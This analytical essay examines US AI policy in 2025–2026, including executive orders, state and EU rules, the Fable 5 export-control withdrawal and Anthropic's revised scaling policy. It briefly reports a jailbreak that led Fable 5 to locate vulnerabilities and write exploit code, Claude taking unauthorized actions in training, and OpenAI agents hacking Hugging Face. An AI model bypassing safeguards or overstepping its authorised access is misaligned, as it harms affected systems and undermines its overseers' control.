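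The EU code requires signatories to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, along with the risks of cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Anthropic says its framework serves SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", and the framework's match with the European list is probably deliberate. The code may also help explain why Google added manipulation to its policy in September 2025, two months after the code appeared. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its policy that April, but it signed the code and so still has to assess manipulation.

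When it published its compliance framework, Anthropic argued that California's SB 53 "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". This is true of the framework, because the law requires a company to publish material changes within 30 days and give its reasons. But the Responsible Scaling Policy remains a separate document, which Anthropic revised in February 2026. A company that keeps two documents can loosen its voluntary promises without changing its compliance framework.

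### The attempt to remove state rules

In March 2025, OpenAI asked the federal government to preempt state laws on frontier models. In May, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted almost unanimously on 1 July to remove the moratorium from the bill.

The main argument for preempting state laws was the burden they put on companies. In *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (Bloomberg Government, 2025), the lawyer Oliver Roberts argued that companies could face 50 different safety standards and that states were poorly equipped to regulate a technology tied to national security. He suggested preempting only rules on training, testing and deploying frontier models, but admitted that this category would be hard to define.

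Amodei objected that AI was changing too fast for a ten-year ban on state rules, and that the ban could leave nobody overseeing the technology. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he pointed out that no federal law required companies to publish their safety policies, and he asked for a national transparency standard. His argument was stronger against this moratorium than against preemption in general, because the House bill would have removed state rules without replacing them with a federal one.

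The companies' positions on state law did not predict how they would respond to Europe:

| Company | State rules | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Asked Washington to preempt them; asked California to accept the EU code or a CAISI agreement as compliance | Signed |
| Google | Asked Washington to preempt those on frontier models | Signed |
| Meta | Asked for an end to fragmented rules | Refused to sign |
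| Microsoft | No known request in its 2025 submission | Signed |
| Anthropic | Opposed the moratorium and endorsed SB 53, but preferred a federal standard | Signed |
| xAI | No known submission; Musk had supported SB 1047 | Signed only the safety and security chapter |

Meta said the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. Google and OpenAI signed the code while asking the US federal government to override state AI laws. They had less choice in Europe, where the Act would bind them whether or not they signed.

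After the moratorium failed, Trump tried to act without Congress. He signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. According to the law firm DWT (2025), the order aimed to preempt or penalise burdensome state regulation. It created a task force in the Justice Department to sue states and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from them. DWT thought states were certain to challenge any concrete steps. Bullock found the order almost identical in substance to a draft that had leaked in November, so the legal objections he had raised to the draft still applied. Cancelling a state law takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, so an executive order cannot do it by itself.

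Companies kept preparing to comply despite the order. Anthropic published its framework eight days later, and Hochul signed New York's law the same month. On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress four pages of legislative recommendations. The newsletter article *Understanding America’s AI Action Plan, Part II* (2026) describes them as an attempt to make the administration's plan permanent. In July the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on federal oversight and independent evaluation of frontier models.

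### Washington returns in 2026

By then the administration had changed course on frontier models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Officials began drafting an order that would let the government examine such models before release. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, written for the free-market James Madison Institute, Loesel (2026) opposed closer federal control and contrasted it with the administration's earlier hands-off approach.

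Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The text, in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), begins by praising the removal of "bureaucratic constraints" that Biden had placed on developers. It then sets up a process with several steps:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
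3. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

A May draft would have allowed up to 90 days of government access, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order describes the scheme as voluntary and states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval before release.

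Trump's June order asked companies to hand over the model itself but required no written reports, which Biden's order had required without demanding the model. Trump's order was also narrower. It covered only cyber abilities, while Biden's had also covered biological weapons and systems that evade human control. DWT (2026) noted that the June order did not mention preemption or the national disclosure standard that the White House had wanted in December. The firm also asked whether officials would use early access to win concessions from developers.

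#### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. On 12 June the company received an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either version. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an Axios report that officials had earlier tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

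The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration, and that CAISI's researchers found the safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Both claims come from the company whose product was at stake. The directive had given no details of the security concern.

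Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce". Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued nearly two years of testing models with the government, but Anthropic had never offered so many commitments before.

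The legal basis for the directive was doubtful. An essay in the Harvard Law Review called the export regulations a "strained fit" for restricting access to a model. Classifying the models under a category for model weights would have been more direct, but in May 2025 Trump's Commerce Department had rescinded Biden's AI diffusion rule, which was to create that category.

#### GPT-5.6 and the argument over licensing

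OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it first released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The company said it did not believe such a process should become "the long-term default", according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026). Altman called the limited launch "bad news". On 8 July the administration approved a broad release.

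Dean Ball, who had worked on the AI Action Plan at the White House, wrote on the day of the GPT-5.6 announcement that the voluntary scheme was really an involuntary licensing system. He had predicted this when Trump signed the order, and in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) he said events had proved him right. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches the same conclusion from the left. In it, Adam Conner argues that after what happened to Anthropic, no company could treat a government request as optional. He considers Biden's requirements small by comparison.

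Two cases are weak evidence of a system, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to cooperate. Conner also concedes that another administration might have acted the same way against Anthropic. His argument about official discretion is stronger. An ordinary licensing law tells applicants what standard to meet and lets them appeal. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat rival companies alike. This mattered especially for Anthropic, which had been in a legal dispute with the Pentagon since February.

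Protect Democracy, a group that campaigns against abuses of executive power, went to court to obtain the document (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the public still did not know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a ban could affect Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5 before its release.

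Companies that had welcomed Trump's light approach to regulation now had less certainty than they had under Biden. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some in the industry wanted a return to "Biden-style regulation".

### Calls for regulation

Anthropic asked for stronger rules two days before the government withdrew the company's models. In an essay reported in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei called for mandatory tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He said that Mythos had made the danger undeniable, and that Anthropic had previously concentrated on transparency laws and chip controls because these "felt like all that was possible". If so, the company had limited its earlier requests partly to suit the politics of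 the time.

The directive of 12 June was awkward for him because the government had just used the kind of power he wanted it to have. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) repeated that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

OpenAI also changed its message that month. In a blueprint for governing frontier AI, it proposed evaluations for severe risks, comparable transparency reports and a stronger CAISI that would also measure how far AI was improving itself. In March 2025, it had offered only voluntary testing, in return for protection from state laws. According to a commentary published by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), the blueprint "reads as a list of obligations", but some of them could not work until others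 were in place.

In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* to argue for slowing AI development, and Altman and Musk both responded favourably. On 30 November he followed it with a plan for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that the size of the risks depends on the choices of developers and the societies that govern them. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators based inside the companies and a government power to block dangerous training. He also wanted companies to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

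The law he proposed would set this wait at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version for itself and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The delay is a change in safety function because it alters when a model is built. The shorter wait suggests Anthropic thought it would lose too much ground to competitors if it alone waited 60 days.

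In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. That charge is stronger against this plan than it was against SB 53, which mainly required companies to publish information. A rule that slows every company tends to preserve their ranking, and Anthropic was now ahead. Karpf (2026), who supports regulation, had raised a related concern in September in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He agreed that commercial competition made the risks worse, but he did not think Amodei should be the one to set the pace, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

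There are two good replies to the charge of regulatory capture. A waiting period hurts the company with the strongest model most, because that company has the most to gain from using its model straight away. And in September Anthropic's largest rivals had supported the idea of a slowdown, which they would be unlikely to do if they saw it as a way for Anthropic to hold them back. Neither reply addresses the effect on small companies trying to catch up, so the exact threshold at which the rules apply would matter a great deal.

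In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative National Review, Terry (2026) wrote that Amodei's proposals had met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". They may do better from January 2027, when Democrats will control both houses of Congress. Amodei wants federal law to be what Parekh calls "a floor, not a ceiling", which would leave California and New York free to require more.

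## How much of the change can be traced to the federal retreat?

In the week Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, some AI professionals told IAPP that the revocation would give companies permission to push back against safety efforts. Others thought safety-minded companies would continue to shape the rules under the new administration.

Venkatasubramanian made the more specific forecast, that companies might pause safety measures, resist working with safety institutes around the world, and try harder to water down the EU's guidance on its AI Act. If he was right, companies would have left testing agreements, refused the EU code or dropped safeguards more often after January 2025 than before. If the optimists were right, rules written after the revocation would resemble what careful companies already did.

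The optimists' predictions held up well outside Washington. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the institute GovAI, describes company safety policies as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. Venkatasubramanian's forecast was less accurate on testing, since the number of companies with federal agreements rose from two to five, and most frontier companies signed the EU code. But several did weaken their written commitments. Both predictions can hold for the same company. Anthropic, for example, endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025 and five months later dropped its own promise to pause development.

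The timing of these changes, the audience for each document and the differences between companies help show whether the revocation caused any of the changes.

### What began before January 2025

OpenAI closed two of its best-known safety teams while Biden's order was in force. One was the Superalignment team, set up in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining staff to other groups. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products".

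In October 2024 OpenAI also closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AI that matches human abilities. Its head, Miles Brundage, left to do independent policy research. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier company was ready for such AI.

Companies were also fighting safety legislation before Trump returned to office. California's SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest models write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it in the summer of 2024. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules, seven months before it asked the White House for federal preemption of state laws. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The companies split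 in much the same way over state law in 2025.

Anthropic's policy also changed early. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version let the company loosen its safeguards because of a rival only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, Anthropic widened this exception to any case in which another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. The argument that one company's caution should depend on its rivals' was thus in the policy three months before the revocation.

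Executives' public language had also started to change before the new president took office. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) coded 14 texts that AI executives published between 2017 and 2025, sentence by sentence, for excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. He found that this trust generally increased, and that the executives' positions moved further apart, after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Fourteen texts are too few to rule out another shift in 2025.

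Some changes can't be dated precisely enough to trace them to the federal retreat. For example, nobody outside OpenAI knows when it decided on each edit in its April 2025 safety policy.

An early start also does not rule out federal influence. Trump had campaigned on revoking the order, so a company could have acted in anticipation, though the Superalignment team closed almost six months before the election. The revocation could also have sped up a change already under way.

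### Who the documents were for

If companies were adjusting their language to the new administration, the change should be largest in documents written for it. OpenAI fits this pattern, since it used the word "safety" much less often in what it wrote to the federal government but not on its website.

Anthropic also wrote differently for different readers. Amodei left severe risks out of his October 2025 reply to David Sacks. Four months later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defined catastrophic risk as including "existential threats" and described how an AI system might sabotage the training of its successors. Anthropic wrote the policy for staff, customers and safety researchers, and evidently saw no need to soften it.

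There are exceptions. The Frontier Model Forum used "safety" freely in its own letter to the White House, and Pichai left severe risks out of a speech to an international audience in Paris. The new administration is still a good explanation for much of what companies wrote to Washington, but it does not necessarily explain how they tested their models.

### One government, different choices

The American companies all faced the same federal policy but moved in different directions. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its safety policy in April 2025, and Google added manipulation to its own in September. Anthropic and OpenAI introduced stronger protections against biological misuse. Meta and xAI published their first safety policies, and Meta later refused to sign the EU code.

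The revocation cannot explain these differences by itself, but it could have mattered in combination with what each company already wanted. Permission to do less only affects a company that wants to do less, so the pessimists should have expected mixed results. Their prediction would look weaker if the companies least interested in safety had improved the most. Meta and xAI did improve from a very low base, but they did so by adopting policies they had promised in Seoul while Biden was president.

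A better comparison would include companies not subject to American policy. If European and Chinese developers weakened their commitments as much as American companies did in 2025, the cause was probably something they all shared, such as competition. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is little help because it has no results for DeepSeek or Alibaba from before 2025.

### DeepSeek, competition and new laws

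DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked the order. The model roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests, cost much less to use, and was free to download. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Altman called R1 impressive and said OpenAI would bring forward some of its releases.

This makes the shorter tests that OpenAI's staff described in April 2025 hard to interpret. A company that rushed out a model that spring could have been responding to the government no longer asking for test results or to a rival catching up. Both reasons date from the same day, so timing cannot distinguish their effects. Altman's remark is direct evidence that R1 affected OpenAI's release schedule, but there is no similar statement about the revocation.

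Competition between American companies is an older explanation for the change. New legal duties could also explain it, because a company that has to publish a safety framework in California or Europe may move promises from its voluntary policy into a compliance document. The table lists what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | What should be visible if it is right | What happened |
|---|---|---|
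| Federal retreat | Changes soon after January 2025, mainly in documents for Washington and in work that only Washington had asked for | OpenAI's letter fits; federal testing agreements grew instead of shrinking |
| DeepSeek's R1 | Earlier releases and more arguments about China from February 2025 | Altman promised earlier releases; every company cited China in March |
| Commercial competition | Changes under both presidents, often close to a product launch | OpenAI's safety teams closed in 2024; Anthropic narrowed a security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 |
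| New legal duties | Promises that move into compliance documents and follow the wording of the law | Anthropic published a separate compliance framework; Google added manipulation two months after the EU code appeared |

These explanations overlap. The administration cited DeepSeek's success to argue for deregulation, and companies cited it to argue for preemption. Competition also does more damage when no law holds every company to the same standard.

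The renewed federal interest in 2026 doesn't clearly separate the effect of the federal retreat from other causes. If federal indifference had weakened companies' commitments, renewed interest should have strengthened them, and OpenAI and Anthropic did both ask for tougher rules in June 2026. But Claude Mythos Preview had both prompted the federal interest and given the companies their own reason to worry.

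### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The best evidence for a direct link is the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The company weakened a central commitment in that version and, when announcing it, mentioned federal policy as part of the reason.

Anthropic had previously described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It kept that general commitment when it loosened the policy's wording in October 2024. In 2026 it replaced the commitment with two lists: the safeguards it thinks every frontier company should have, and what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals.

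The gap between what Anthropic recommends for all companies and what it promises to do itself is widest for the most capable systems. One threshold covers AI that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic recommends that any company with such a system be able to show that even well-resourced attackers could not steal it and that the system itself is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, complete logs of its critical development work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and public reports on the results. It says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

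Anthropic kept its existing protections, including its filters against weapons requests, and expanded what it discloses. It now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal models that pose significant extra risk, and explaining why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. It also sets public safety goals in a separate roadmap, though it says these are not hard commitments. Under the definitions used for safety function, the company weakened its rule on when to stop but strengthened its rules on disclosure.

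#### The reasons Anthropic gave

In the policy itself, Anthropic cites competition from its rivals as the reason. It describes a "collective action problem": if one developer paused to put safeguards in place while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It says this has not happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

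In the blog post announcing the policy, Anthropic wrote that governments had come to favour competitiveness and growth, and that "safety-oriented discussions have yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level", according to The Star's *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers* (2026).

Another reason was that risk was hard to measure. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) said on its policy updates page that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. It acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like.

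Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that more than nine months after activating its stricter protections against weapons misuse, and after a large randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He had once expected models to cross a clear line early enough for governments to act, but he found a wide "grey zone" in which a pause would look alarmist.

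He also thought the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to pause or slow down under its own rules. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

Unlike Anthropic's official documents, Karnofsky ranked these reasons. He wrote that the revision was mainly about design flaws, not a sudden realisation that regulation was unlikely. He called that realisation "not a very recent update". But he said that things might be different if there were broad political will to treat AI like nuclear power.

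#### How far this supports a direct link

In Karnofsky's account, the federal climate was a background condition for the change. Executive Order 14110 had never required a pause, so Anthropic would have faced the same problem with its rivals if the order had stayed in force. Only a binding law could have solved it, and Congress had not passed one under Biden either. The revocation did have an indirect effect, because it made such a law look less likely.

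The timing does not establish whether the revocation prompted the change. Karnofsky started pushing for the change in February 2025, within weeks of the revocation. But he had also joined Anthropic full-time that January with the policy as his main job, which explains the timing equally well. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, recalled that staff were discussing something like the new approach as early as January.

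Karnofsky had a reason to play down politics and competition, since he was defending a decision he had argued for. But some of what he wrote was unflattering to Anthropic. He said the company was responsible for giving people the impression that it had bound itself, and that he did not believe any frontier company would pause for long because of a voluntary policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* similarly reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

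### Critics and the Pentagon

Critics mostly blamed Anthropic and its competitors and said less about the federal government. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, described a vicious circle in which weaker commitments speed up development and faster development weakens commitments further. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argued that the company had broken a promise people relied on when deciding whether to work for it or support it. He quoted Oliver Habryka, a long-standing critic of the company, who said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them.

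Habryka nevertheless thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. thezvi gave the company credit for announcing the change before it had to break the old rule. Williams and Freund also viewed the change negatively at first, but came to think that the new reports were valuable and that a pause was unlikely under either version of the policy. They worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitment without the added disclosure.

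The critics' best argument is that Anthropic cited the political climate as a reason, when a leading AI company is itself part of that climate. One commenter quoted by thezvi argued that Amodei had spent years telling the public a pause was unrealistic, so he could not blame others for the lack of political will. Williams and Freund argued more mildly that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for it. By June 2026 Amodei was asking for mandatory tests and a government power to block releases, which partly met this objection.

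Anthropic announced the new policy on the same day that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei an ultimatum. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. If Anthropic did not give way by Friday, it could lose a $200 million contract and be labelled a supply-chain risk. Officials also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting requirement, to make Anthropic supply its technology without those limits.

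Some readers connected the two events because of their timing. A source told Duffy and Eadicicco, in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, that they were unrelated. The source was anonymous, but the record supports the claim. According to Thomas, staff had been able to read drafts close to the final policy for at least three months. Anthropic also refused the Pentagon's demand that same week. If it had been rewriting its safety rules to please the administration, it would have had little reason to give up a large contract over two other restrictions.

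Trump announced on 27 February that the government would cancel the contract, and the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 5 March. A federal judge in California found in August that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing authorised military work.

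When the government revoked the order in January 2025, it stopped asking companies for safety information. In February 2026 it applied a different kind of pressure by penalising one company for keeping limits on how customers could use its model. Other companies could conclude from the penalty that they may lose government business if they restrict how their models are used.

### A pause without a promise

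In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought that appropriate. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on 1 September that the company had paused work in some training environments to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers around its models. OpenAI had committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, after its agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

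Both pauses were limited, and neither was the open-ended halt that Anthropic's original policy described. But they came after Anthropic had dropped its promise, and OpenAI's policy had not required a pause in these circumstances either. A series of embarrassing incidents prompted them. Fortune (2026) reported that some in the industry also credited "Pacing the Frontier", a July letter in which more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary.

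### What staff have said

The revocation could also have weakened safety researchers' position inside companies without any written policy changing. A researcher who wants another month of tests has a stronger case if the government expects to see the results, and may lose the argument if that expectation disappears.

There is very little public testimony on this question. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, wrote that the company had rewritten its policy for "an environment that's less promising than we'd expected for policy and coordination". Thomas said the original approach had failed to become law partly because of "changing political will", but also because other companies had done little to adopt it and precise thresholds were hard to set years in advance. Both comments, which thezvi collected, were about the prospects for regulation. Neither man said that he or a colleague had lost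 an internal argument because Trump had revoked the order.

Karnofsky wrote the most about how safety work gets done inside a company. Anthropic's filters against weapons requests needed help from many teams with other priorities, and he thought those teams helped because the company had publicly declared the goal and its leaders supported it. In his account, the prospect of public embarrassment and annoyed managers motivated people. He did not mention federal officials as a source of pressure on those teams, but he said policymakers cared "enormously" about whether a safety practice would slow the industry down, which suggests that staff could expect little help from them with practices that would.

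Leike's resignation is evidence against giving the order too much credit. He complained about a lack of computing power and attention less than seven months after Biden signed it, when companies still had to report their test results. Any backing the order gave to safety staff was not enough to prevent his team from being disbanded.

The July 2026 letter shows that many employees wanted the government's help, but it doesn't show that they had lost that help in January 2025. Amodei signed the letter, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours, so the employees were hardly opposing management.

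Most of the direct testimony therefore comes from three people at one company, all of whom were defending its decision. Staff at Google, Meta and xAI have said almost nothing about this in public, and anyone who lost an internal argument over such a decision may be bound by a confidentiality agreement or worried about their career. Minutes or emails in which a manager cited the revocation as a reason to cut a test would be much better evidence, but none have become public.
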